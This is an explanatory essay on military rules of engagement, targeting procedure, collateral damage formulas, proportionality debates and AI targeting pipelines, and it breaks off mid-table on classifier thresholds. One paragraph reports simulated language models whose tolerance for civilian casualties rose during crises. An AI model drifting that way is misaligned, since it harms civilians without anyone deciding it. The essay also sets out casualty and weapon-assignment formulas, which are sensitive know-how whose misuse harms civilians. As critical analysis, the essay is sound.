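# Targeting rules and rules of engagement for military AI: ethical deliberation and engineering optimisation

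## What are rules of engagement, and how is a target approved?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders in which a state or a commander specifies when, where, against whom and how forces may use force. Targeting is the staff work of applying those orders, and the law behind them, to particular attacks. Staff choose what to strike, check that they may strike it, match a weapon to it and estimate whom else the attack will hurt. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. Some programs search imagery and intercepted communications for possible targets and rank them, and some weapons select and attack a target without human intervention. In both cases, someone has to specify beforehand what counts as a target, how certain the identification must be and how much civilian harm is acceptable.

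### The duties in law

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its fullest written rules on attacks are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I, 1977).

Article 48 sets out the basic duty of distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting (Article 51). Under Article 52, an object may be attacked only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house is normally a civilian object, but it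 can become a military objective when soldiers fire from it.

The scope of the definition is disputed. The main American doctrine on targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), includes objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, though it acknowledges that the treaty does not use that word. An oil field whose exports pay for a war may be a target on that reading, but is a civilian object on a stricter one.

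Even when a target is lawful, the attack must be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the Protocol provides no unit for comparing them.

Article 57 sets out the practical precautions required of those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. They must also give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. *Principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, also covers the defender's duties under Article 58 to protect civilians under its control. The word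 "feasible" leaves room for interpretation, but Queguiner, in an article for the journal of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that the rules on precautions are still clear standards of conduct, and that their wording is flexible because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable in war.

The United States has signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. That matters less than it might because, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook, customary law has parallel rules that bind the parties in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

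### A layer between the law and the order

Pilots and platoon leaders follow orders shaped by ROE rather than working directly from Article 57. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew et al., 2009) describes ROE as a mixture of legal limits and national policy that differs from state to state. Some states, for example, permit their forces to cause less civilian harm than IHL would allow. Maurizio Moreno, then president of the institute that published the handbook, wrote in its foreword that ROE are often stricter than the law but may never permit more than the law does. ROE are guidance in some armed forces and lawful commands in others.

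Military purpose is the remaining ingredient. In the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), US Army lawyers explain that ROE can keep an incident from setting off an unwanted escalation, or confine a unit on a training exercise abroad to self-defence so that everyone remembers it is an exercise. Three kinds of rule from that handbook give the flavour:

- A unit commander may always defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.
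- Once an authorised official has declared an enemy force hostile, US units may attack its members on sight. They no longer have to wait for a threatening act. They still may not attack anyone who is surrendering, or who is out of the fight through wounds or sickness.
- Forces may not use a particular weapon or tactic until a named higher authority, such as the Secretary of Defense, releases it.

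With the second kind, the declaration changes the question a soldier has to answer from what a person is doing to who that person is. The two questions call for different evidence.

Real ROE are mostly secret. The standing American rules are classified SECRET, apart from some published extracts, so outsiders learn what ROE look like from teaching texts such as the Sanremo handbook and the later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*. The oldest popular example is a rebel officer's supposed order to his men at Bunker Hill in 1775 not to shoot until they saw the whites of their enemies' eyes. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a textbook on the law of armed conflict, mentions the order with the joke that it is too clear and too brief to qualify.

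### One planned strike

Van Hoofstat (2017), a targeteer (a specialist who analyses targets and works out how to strike them), included a sample target card in a set of training slides. The target is a headquarters, to be struck with a Mk-82 bomb. The aim is to weaken an enemy's command so that its forces can mount fewer attacks on civilians in Tripoli. The card also includes a collateral damage estimate, the forecast of civilian deaths and damage that staff make before an attack. The estimate is "D:250, N:12", which apparently means 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and the card carries the restriction "Night time attack only".

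A card like this takes a good deal of paperwork. Suppose an American staff were handling the same headquarters under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's procedure. The commander first states objectives and priorities. Analysts then study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence, fuel supply and command, and look for the parts that matter most and can least withstand an attack. For a headquarters, they would ask how soon another post could take over its work. Someone nominates the headquarters as a target and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, the location and the reasoning linking it to the commander's objective.

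The commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, meaning to check whether the analysts are right about its identity and function. Vetting is optional. The agencies lack the capacity to vet every target, so it is meant for those that have a high risk of mistaken identity or that civilians may also be using. The agencies report any doubts to the commander, who is not bound by them.

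Staff also consult the no-strike list, which holds hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other places that the law or the ROE protect. A place may be listed for legal or political reasons. Germany therefore recorded a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), a targeting doctrine that the alliance has since replaced, stating that not every attack on a listed place breaks the law. A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it. A US commander must then request its removal from the list before anyone can authorise a strike.

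If the headquarters is not on such a list, a board validates it by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the ROE. The headquarters then goes on a target list, or on a restricted list if the strike must meet special conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

Staff next calculate how many bombs of what type will do the wanted damage, using the target's size and hardness and the height and angle of release. Trained and certified personnel estimate the collateral damage. Van Hoofstat's slides divide that estimate into five levels, the first four with distances of 500, 200, 100 and 20 metres and the fifth with a count of expected casualties. A high estimate can mean that a higher authority must approve the strike, for instance when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number, called the casualty cut-off. In the American system the most sensitive cases go to the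 Secretary of Defense or the President. American doctrine also rules out deciding a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and the estimate informs the commander's judgement of proportionality without replacing it.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law and the ROE throughout the process, but the commander decides. The commander usually approves, rejects or amends a whole list of targets, ranked by priority, for a set period. Planners draw a line across the draft list where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out, so even a lawful target will probably have to wait if it ranks below the line.

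Checks continue after approval. During the operation, staff ask whether striking the headquarters still serves the objective and whether its location is still accurate, and crews and operations staff check its identification again. Allies do not entirely agree on when positive identification must happen. Italy recorded a reservation to the NATO doctrine, holding that only short-notice strikes always require it during the execution phase.

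After the attack, analysts assess the damage to the headquarters, the performance of the bomb and the harm to civilians, and they recommend whether to strike again. Their findings go back into the next round of planning.

### A strike decided in minutes

Much of this process is less visible when a target turns up unexpectedly. US forces then use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. After a sensor detects something, staff establish what and where it is, keep track of it, check the restrictions and the likely civilian harm, choose a weapon and decide whether to strike. An aircraft with its own sensors and bombs may complete the first five steps by itself, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

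Planned strikes differ from quick ones in the time available to plan them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against assuming that planned strikes are for buildings and quick ones for vehicles, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets and may learn of a fixed target too late to include it in the plan.

The legal duties stay the same when time is short. Officially, the general standards for intelligence do too, although the people who decide may know much less about the target. The American advice for urgent targets is to make as many decisions as possible in advance. A commander names the kinds of target that justify haste, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force or a wanted leader whose location has just been reported, and says how much risk is acceptable in attacking them. The commander may accept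 more danger to civilians to hit such weapons quickly in a major campaign than in a limited operation.

A faster strike therefore relies more on judgements that people made and wrote down earlier, when they could only imagine the situation.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

Autonomous weapon systems rely most heavily on these earlier judgements. The usual definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed in January 2023. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it covers any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator can supervise and override also count, as long as they could proceed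 without the operator. The 2012 version said "human operator", but dropping "human" changes little because, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out, the new text defines an operator as a person.

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or analyses targets while a person formally decides on the attack. It could handle the nomination, ranking or casualty estimate for the headquarters in Tripoli. Because it does not engage targets itself, it falls outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the commander accepts every item on its list. Both kinds of system might use the same image-recognition program, but only a decision-support system requires a person to decide on the attack after a target is selected.

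The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who use these weapons must also comply with the law of war and the applicable ROE. Deciding how much judgement is appropriate, and whether a person who approves a machine's proposal is exercising any, is harder than defining the terms.

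Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wrote in July that "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning, while an update of the directive was pending. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the American wording clear but so broad that it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. Read literally, it might even cover a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. A narrower definition also causes problems. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

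A United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons based on whether they can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is also too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. The definition matters because a ban or a duty of human control applies to whatever it covers, so a state that wants to keep a weapon has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes that weapon. Lundgren and Wood instead propose a broad base definition, to which lawyers or engineers add the details each purpose needs.

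### Optimisation and deliberation

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both need instructions, which engineers have a standard way of writing as an optimisation problem. Optimisation means finding the best action for a given objective and given limits. The program must choose an action $a$ from the available set $A$ to maximise $f(a)$, subject to $g_i(a) \le c_i$ for every limit $i$. Here $f$ is called the objective function. Each condition is a constraint, which the chosen action must satisfy no matter how much breaking it would increase $f$. In a strike, $f$ might be the probability of putting the headquarters out of action, $g_1$ the expected number of civilian casualties and $c_1$ the highest number allowed.

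Deliberation means giving and weighing reasons to decide what the objective and the limits should be. People who deliberate can ask why the headquarters matters, or whether disrupting it would protect anyone in Tripoli, and they can conclude that the staff has posed the wrong problem. An optimiser cannot do this, because it takes $f$ and $c_1$ as given.

Van Hoofstat's card involves both ethical deliberation and optimisation. Moving the attack from day to night cuts the expected casualties from 250 to 12. Once the staff have decided to keep casualties low, a program that compared hours of attack could find that answer, and might find a better one by also comparing bombs, fuses and angles of approach. Such a search cannot establish that 12 casualties are acceptable for this headquarters. If the limit were ten and no option met it, the staff would have to choose between dropping the target,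 waiting and arguing for a different limit, and they would need reasons for their choice.

Targeting staffs can therefore combine the two, and already do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe one analysis centre whose engineers and modellers produce "optimized target sets" to support a commander's objectives. They also say the purpose of weapon selection is to use force efficiently "while minimizing collateral damage and waste of resources". Those aims can conflict, for example if a larger bomb is more likely to destroy a headquarters but also more likely to kill the neighbours. Before a program can find the best option, someone has to decide how much added risk to the neighbours is acceptable for a better chance of destroying the headquarters, or set a limit on the harm.

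Armed forces have long used numbers in targeting and will continue to. They have to decide which of the choices behind an attack they can fix in advance and hand to an optimising program, and which must remain open to argument among people who will be accountable for the result.

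## Can harm to civilians be weighed by a formula?

American staffs use a standard calculation to produce figures like the 250 and 12 on Van Hoofstat's target card. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) sets out the procedure, but not the weapons tables it relies on. A later edition (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) still pairs the no-strike process with an estimation method, and the August 2026 syllabus for a five-day analysts' course (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) cites an edition dated July 2024.

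The calculation forecasts harm to civilians but does not determine whether that harm is proportionate. People who accept the forecast still disagree about whether any formula could do so.

### From a map to a number

Staff first ask whether they have positively identified the target and whether any civilians or protected places lie within reach of the weapon. If so, they ask whether a different weapon or method of attack would spare them and still achieve the attack's purpose. If not, they estimate how many civilians the attack will kill or injure. Finally, they ask whether that harm is excessive and whether a higher commander has to decide.

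Much of this consists of measuring distances. The tables give each weapon a collateral effects radius, which is the distance within which its fragments, debris or blast exceed an accepted threshold of danger, plus an allowance for error. The error combines the weapon's scatter around its aiming point ($D$) with the uncertainty about the target's location ($L$). Each is the radius of a circle that should contain 90 per cent of cases, and the total error is $\sqrt{D^2 + L^2}$. For example, a scatter of 8 metres and a location error of 6 metres give a total error of 10 metres. Analysts draw a circle with the collateral effects radius around the target and search it for homes, schools and other civilian places, using images normally no more than 90 days old.

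Analysts work through the five levels of the estimate in order and stop at the first that gives a result of "low", unless the target has a special feature, such as a partly civilian use.

| Level | What the staff assume or specify | When the result is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US arsenal | The area holds no civilian places or involuntary human shields, and the target has no civilian use and poses no chemical or environmental hazard |
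| 2 | A precision-guided weapon, type still open | No civilian place lies within the guided-weapon radius |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | No civilian place lies within that warhead's radius |
| 4 | Usually a delayed fuze, so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target, and a set direction of approach | Neighbouring buildings are far enough away to suffer less than 1 per cent structural damage |
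| 5 | Every reasonable way of reducing the harm already tried | The casualty estimate is no higher than the casualty cut-off |

Each level shrinks the danger area by restricting the attackers. A crew that must approach from one direction may have to fly over air defences, and a bomb that explodes underground may do less damage to the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore treat the method as a balance between risks to the mission, to their own forces and to civilians. An engineer can calculate the distance at which the risk of injury falls to a given threshold, but someone has to decide which threshold counts as "low". At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing on open ground outside the danger area, in summer clothes, has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious or fatal wound.

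Only Level 5 counts people. For each affected building, the estimate is

$$C = \frac{A \times p}{1000} \times d \times f$$

where $A$ is the floor area in square feet, $p$ is the share of it inside the danger area, $d$ is the number of people per 1,000 square feet and $f$ is a casualty factor. The commands responsible for each region supply separate densities for day, night and special events.

Suppose a block of flats and a school stand near the headquarters. The flats have 6,000 square feet of floor, half of it inside the danger area, with two people per 1,000 square feet by day and eight by night. The school has 10,000 square feet, all inside the area, with 20 people per 1,000 square feet by day and nobody at night. Both stand in the outer half of the radius, where the casualty factor for people indoors is 0.25. The flats add 1.5 casualties by day and 6 by night, and the school adds 50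 by day. The staff round up and report 52 by day and 6 by night, without separating the dead from the injured.

The casualty factor's only other value is 1. It applies to people outdoors, and to a whole building if any part of it falls within the inner half of the radius. If the staff moved the aiming point slightly, so that one corner of the flats fell within that inner half, the night estimate would rise from 6 to 24.

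### What the number leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts never to present the estimate as an expected "casualty count". The estimate leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passing drivers and pedestrians, and assumes that the weapon works and the crew delivers it as planned. Analysts do not have to make an estimate for tank guns, machine guns, or most guns and rockets fired from aircraft, although the law of proportionality still applies to these weapons.

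The formula's largest omission may be mistaken identity. According to the same instruction, feedback from operations showed that most incidents of collateral damage came from misidentifying the target. The formula counts people near the target, but it counts people inside only if the staff know that the target has a civilian use or that the enemy is holding human shields there. The estimate therefore leaves out a family whose home has been mistaken for a headquarters.

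An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how much a decision to strike depends on what the staff know. The bomb was aimed at two snipers on the second floor of a building. Defense Daily reports that it set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused had he known.

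Single disasters do not show whether the estimates are generally too high or too low. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to measure how much one estimation tool reduces casualties, because so many other things affect them. Larry Lewis, who worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said such statistics were needed because predicted and actual harm differ. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in Iraq in 2003, recalled using old census figures and said the military never checks predicted deaths against actual ones. If he is right, the military lacks the feedback it needs to correct the formula's densities or casualty factors. It could fix this fault in how it uses the method without settling any moral question.

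### The cut-off as a rule about approval

At Level 5 the staff compare their casualty estimate with the cut-off in the ROE. The label "low" therefore depends on the ROE as well as on the number of expected casualties, so six expected casualties are "low" if the cut-off is ten and "high" if it is zero. The 2009 instruction let the Secretary of Defense or the President delegate their authority over strikes above the cut-off.

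An invented case shows why this cut-off is not a test of proportionality. Suppose it is set at ten expected civilian deaths. A local commander then has the authority to approve a strike on a sleeping enemy courier that would probably kill four civilians in the same house. If the enemy can replace the courier by morning, four deaths are very likely excessive, which would make the strike unlawful even though it is well below the cut-off. The next day, staff find a missile launcher about to fire on the port that supplies an entire army. They expect a strike on it to kill 14 civilians, so the decision goes to a higher commander, who may lawfully approve it if nothing less harmful would stop the launch. The duty to take precautions also applies, whatever the expected death toll. If the courier will leave the house unaccompanied at dawn and the attackers are able to wait, they must wait.

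Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the cut-offs began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, he headed a drone operations cell that had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because four people were standing around Omar and nobody could prove they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that a commander could answer a doubting lawyer by pointing to a limit already approved. By Gersten's account, the cut-offs began partly as a way to let strikes go ahead.

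The limits on expected civilian deaths varied widely. In Iraq in 2003 the limit was 30. Later, Gersten said, it was 30 for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander. For most targets it stayed at zero during much of the Obama administration, until the ROE were relaxed at the end of 2016. Strikes expected to kill civilians could still go ahead under a zero limit. When Gersten needed to go as high as 15 in the campaign against Islamic State, he called the head of Central Command, who left the decision to him every time. Gersten may have called only when the case was strong, or the extra approval may not have been much of a check.

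The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018 but kept casualty estimates. Its spokesman said the cut-off had not been "effective or useful", and the Pentagon listed its removal among the lessons of the war against Islamic State. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected that the limit had been a "forcing mechanism" that made commanders discuss civilian deaths before entering a new theatre. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said that lower limits brought less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired general, thought that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco doubted that any cut-off was worth much when nobody checked the estimates behind it.

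They argued mostly about whether a numerical cut-off makes commanders behave better. A cut-off can improve their behaviour and still be a poor measure of proportionality, just as a speed limit can save lives without defining dangerous driving.

### Why lawyers resist a formula

A formula for proportionality would have to put civilian harm and military advantage on one scale. Poland and Syria objected that there is no such scale when states were negotiating Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the rule, as Noll (2013) notes in *Analogy at War*. Noll argues that comparing lives with advantage requires some third thing to which both relate, just as comparing two weights requires a scale. He finds that lawyers regularly admit they cannot say what this third thing is, then explain how to apply the rule anyway. Michael Schmitt, one of the most prolific writers on the law of war, calls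 proportionality a comparison of "dissimilar values" by a highly subjective standard, then discusses what belongs on each side.

Even harm to civilians has no single unit of measurement. The Protocol lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, "or a combination thereof", but gives no weights for comparing them. *Collateral Kids*, an article on children in targeting, shows that armed forces in practice give extra weight to harm to children, whereas the American formula counts a child and an adult the same.

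Some writers have tried to avoid the comparison. Samuel Estreicher argues that the rule only prohibits using more force than the objective requires. As Noll points out, that would permit any number of civilian deaths as long as they were unavoidable. Under another popular test, the commander must treat all civilians identically, whichever side they belong to. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* argues that this test has some value but is insufficient. It rules out discounting foreign civilians, but the commander still has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

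The bridge raises a further difficulty because its value depends on the rest of the campaign. Suppose an armoured column can cross a river by either of two bridges, and an attack on each would kill five civilians. Destroying only one achieves nothing because the column will use the other, so the first attack, judged on its own, brings no advantage and its five deaths are excessive. Destroying both would kill ten civilians but stop the column, which may halt an offensive. A program can evaluate pairs of attacks as easily as single ones, but someone has to decide which attacks to judge together, and lawyers disagree about how far to look beyond the individual attack. If the whole war is treated as the unit, almost any strike can be credited with some of the war's importance.

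Lawyers therefore ask what a reasonable military commander, acting honestly and competently, would have decided with the information available. In a passage that Noll quotes, Joseph Holland, then a legal officer at NATO's military headquarters in Europe, wrote that commanders will never have a "proportionometer". He added that reasonable, experienced commanders would sometimes disagree with each other, and that human rights lawyers would probably judge differently from any of them.

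The standard also governs later investigations. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) explains that investigators may consider only what was known at the time, so a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision. A paper from the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs favours an "administrative model" of review, which respects the field commander's professional discretion but sets some limits on it. A court using this model checks how the commander decided and need not have its own figure for acceptable civilian harm.

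### Every approval implies a rate

Defenders of calculation can accept all of this and reply that commanders make the comparison anyway. A commander who approves a strike expected to kill eight civilians has judged that its advantage justifies at least eight deaths. The rule behind such decisions can be written as

$$H \le kV$$

where $H$ is the expected harm, $V$ is the military advantage and $k$ is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Refusing to write $k$ down does not remove it from the decision.

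Some of the benefit comes even when $k$ is unknown. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a fuel depot with eight expected civilian deaths, then rejects a strike on an ammunition depot with five. If the rule above guided both decisions, then $kV_{\text{fuel}} \ge 8$ and $kV_{\text{ammunition}} < 5$, so the fuel depot must be the more valuable target. If the commander's own priority list ranks the ammunition depot higher, the decisions conflict with the list. The commander may have a good reason, such as weaker intelligence or a less harmful way of dealing with the ammunition, but now has to state it, so that a subordinate, a lawyer or an investigator can dispute it.

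There is also a psychological argument for explicit methods. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the lawyer Amichai Cohen warn, in an article summarised in Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, that people deliberating about proportionality can rely too heavily on gut instinct and emotion, which strong biases distort. A worksheet cannot cure every bias, but it makes a tired staff consider the flats and the school separately before forming an overall impression of the target.

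The reply is a good defence of writing trade-offs down, but a much weaker defence of letting the formula decide. A commander who accepted 50 civilian deaths for every lorry destroyed would be consistent but would still be committing war crimes. Past approvals also do not show that one rate should apply everywhere. Commanders may have had good reasons to treat two cases differently, and a program that fitted a single $k$ to their decisions would average out those reasons along with the mistakes. American targeting doctrine leaves room for such reasons by allowing the use of numbers but forbidding decisions made "solely" by them.

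### What experts said when asked for a number

If trained people roughly agreed on how much harm a given target could justify, engineers might use their answer. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment that tested whether they agree. The journal version is *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020). The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public.

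All participants read about two attacks in wartime, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The descriptions stated that there was no less deadly way to gain the same advantage, so that participants would not confuse proportionality with necessity. Those who accepted the target as legitimate then said whether the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number of deaths they had to name. They could also decline to answer. The researchers varied the order of the cases and whether the attack lay in the past or the future, and first asked some participants about an attack that would kill 30 civilians.

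The academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, which proportionality rules out for a valuable target. The public split fairly evenly between giving an extreme answer and naming a number. For those who named a number, the table shows the highest number of civilian deaths they would permit, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Group | Headquarters, median | Air base, median |
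|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

For the headquarters, the middle half of the academics' answers ranged from 50 to 500, and a few enormous answers pulled their average up to 2,027. Academics' specialisms did not explain their disagreement, nor did officers' combat experience explain theirs. Nationality mattered more, and the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones.

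The experts did take the target's value into account. On average, individual academics and officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, although the officers' median was 50 in both cases. De Wijze and colleagues conclude that experts understand the principle in the abstract but disagree when they apply it, so it may not reliably protect civilians even when armies try to obey it.

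The answers may vary partly because the scenarios were brief. One participant may have imagined a headquarters whose loss would end the war, and another a building whose staff would be working elsewhere by evening. Each answer is an estimate of $kV$ in the formula, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the disagreement is about the value of the target and how much is about the value of the lives. Real commanders know more about $V$. They also rarely have to name a maximum, because they usually decide whether to approve one strike with one estimate of civilian harm. These are reasons to expect less disagreement in practice, though I would be surprised if they removed a tenfold difference.

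The result means that engineers have no agreed value of $k$ to use in software that assesses proportionality. They could use the median, but the academics' median for the headquarters is two and a half times the officers', and choosing which group's to use is a moral and political decision. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that the team had hoped experts would help to establish this "coefficient", but that the experts could not.

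The result is as much of a problem for those who would leave the matter to a reasonable commander. Holland expected such commanders to differ "on occasion". If half of the officers who name a limit choose one between 30 and 200, and the rest go lower or higher, the standard excludes very little, and whether people living near a headquarters survive may depend on which commander is on duty. An earlier experiment suggests that personal politics can also affect such judgements. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) found that 331 legal experts were influenced by both the facts and their ideology when they applied the broader proportionality test that courts use for government measures.

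Cohen told the Israel Democracy Institute that, without an agreed number, lawyers should focus on procedure, examining what a force did before deciding to attack and how it investigated the harm afterwards. In *In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 sequel, three of the original researchers instead suggest understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. They doubt that experts can offer practical guidance on the numbers. Procedure is easier to inspect than character, but a military staff can follow every step and still accept far too many deaths.

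Language models also differ in how much harm to civilians they accept. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose models that newer ones have since overtaken. On an index of tolerance for civilian casualties, LLaMA-3.1 averaged 28.4 and Gemini-2.5 averaged 17.6. Across the models, the index rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. A staff that took targeting advice from one of these models would be adopting its tolerance, which could rise during a crisis without anyone deciding that it should.

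## What does an AI targeting system optimise?

Software that helps to choose targets has to trade civilian harm against military advantage, the same comparison on which experts disagreed widely. This trade-off is seldom written down as one number. A targeting system is usually a series of programs, each of which optimises something different. One may find vehicles in drone video, another estimate who belongs to an armed group, and another match aircraft to targets. An engineer can tune all of these programs without specifying an acceptable number of civilian deaths, but the settings still affect how many civilians die.

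### From sensor to strike

The process starts with data, such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and records of who phones whom. Someone has to decide where to point the sensors. A force that tracks the phones of suspected fighters but rarely checks where displaced families are sheltering will know much more about its targets than about the civilians near them.

A classifier then sorts what the sensors detect into categories such as "truck" and "tank". Older programs followed rules written by people. According to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a machine-learning program instead builds its own rules from labelled examples, so it recognises a missile by its resemblance to things labelled as missiles. Choosing the labels requires judgement. If analysts label everyone on an armed group's payroll as a fighter, the program will look for people who resemble the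 group's clerks and cooks as well as its gunmen.

Detecting an object does not establish that it is a target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Image-recognition software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and helicopters fired on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from work, but the US military rejected his claim.

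The choice of evidence matters even more when the potential target is a person. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target from features that only tend to accompany them. Carrying ammunition for an armed group can make a person a lawful target, while wearing its uniform is only a sign of membership, though often a very good one. Where fighters wear no uniform, a program may have to combine many weak signs. As an illustration, Wolf cites press reports about Israel's Lavender system, without vouching for them. The signs they mention are sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Frequent changes of address are a weak sign because people fleeing bombardment also move often.

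The program turns these signs into a score. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* tells a fictional story in which a system gives residents of a town risk scores from 1 to 10 and classes anyone with seven or more as a member of the enemy army. A man called Christo scores seven. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated social media posts and the share of his online contacts who are enemy soldiers. A cut-off of eight would have excluded Christo, but it would also have excluded any real soldiers who scored seven.

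Next the system ranks the people or objects that pass the cut-off. It might rank them by their importance to the enemy, by the certainty of the identification or by how easily the force can reach them. A ranking that favours people who are easy to locate will put those who are at home near the top, and an attack on them there is likely to kill their families too.

Matching weapons to targets is the most openly mathematical stage. Engineers call it the weapon-target assignment problem. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) gives a standard version, which maximises the expected damage:

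$$\sum_i v_i\left(1-\prod_j (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of target $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one weapon of type $j$ hits it, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of type $j$ weapons fired at it. The expression in the large brackets is the probability of at least one hit. If every weapon has a 0.7 chance of hitting, one weapon fired at a target worth 10 points gains 7 points on average, and a second adds only 2.1. The second weapon would gain 2.8 points against a target worth 4 that has no weapon assigned to it, so the optimiser assigns it there.

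Deciding what the formula counts is a value choice. One version of the formula adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) lists objectives from earlier work, such as destroying the most targets, protecting one's own assets and saving money, and states that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage. They may do so incidentally, for instance by assigning fewer weapons. But an optimiser with no term or limit for civilian harm will choose a larger warhead beside a block of flats whenever it raises the chance of a hit.

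Similar choices arise in systems already in service. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes American software that can rank the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike. In public demonstrations, the software compares them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The interface also displays information about civilians in the area, but that does not mean the ranking uses it.

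### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a program scores 100,000 people in a city, 2,000 of whom are fighters. Its users can choose a loose or a strict threshold. The loose one finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of everyone else as fighters. The strict one finds 60 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
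|---|---|---|
| Fighters found | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Fighters missed | 200 | 800 |
| Civilians wrongly marked | 980 | 98 |
| Share of the list who are civilians | 35% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| F1 score | 0.75 | 0.73 |

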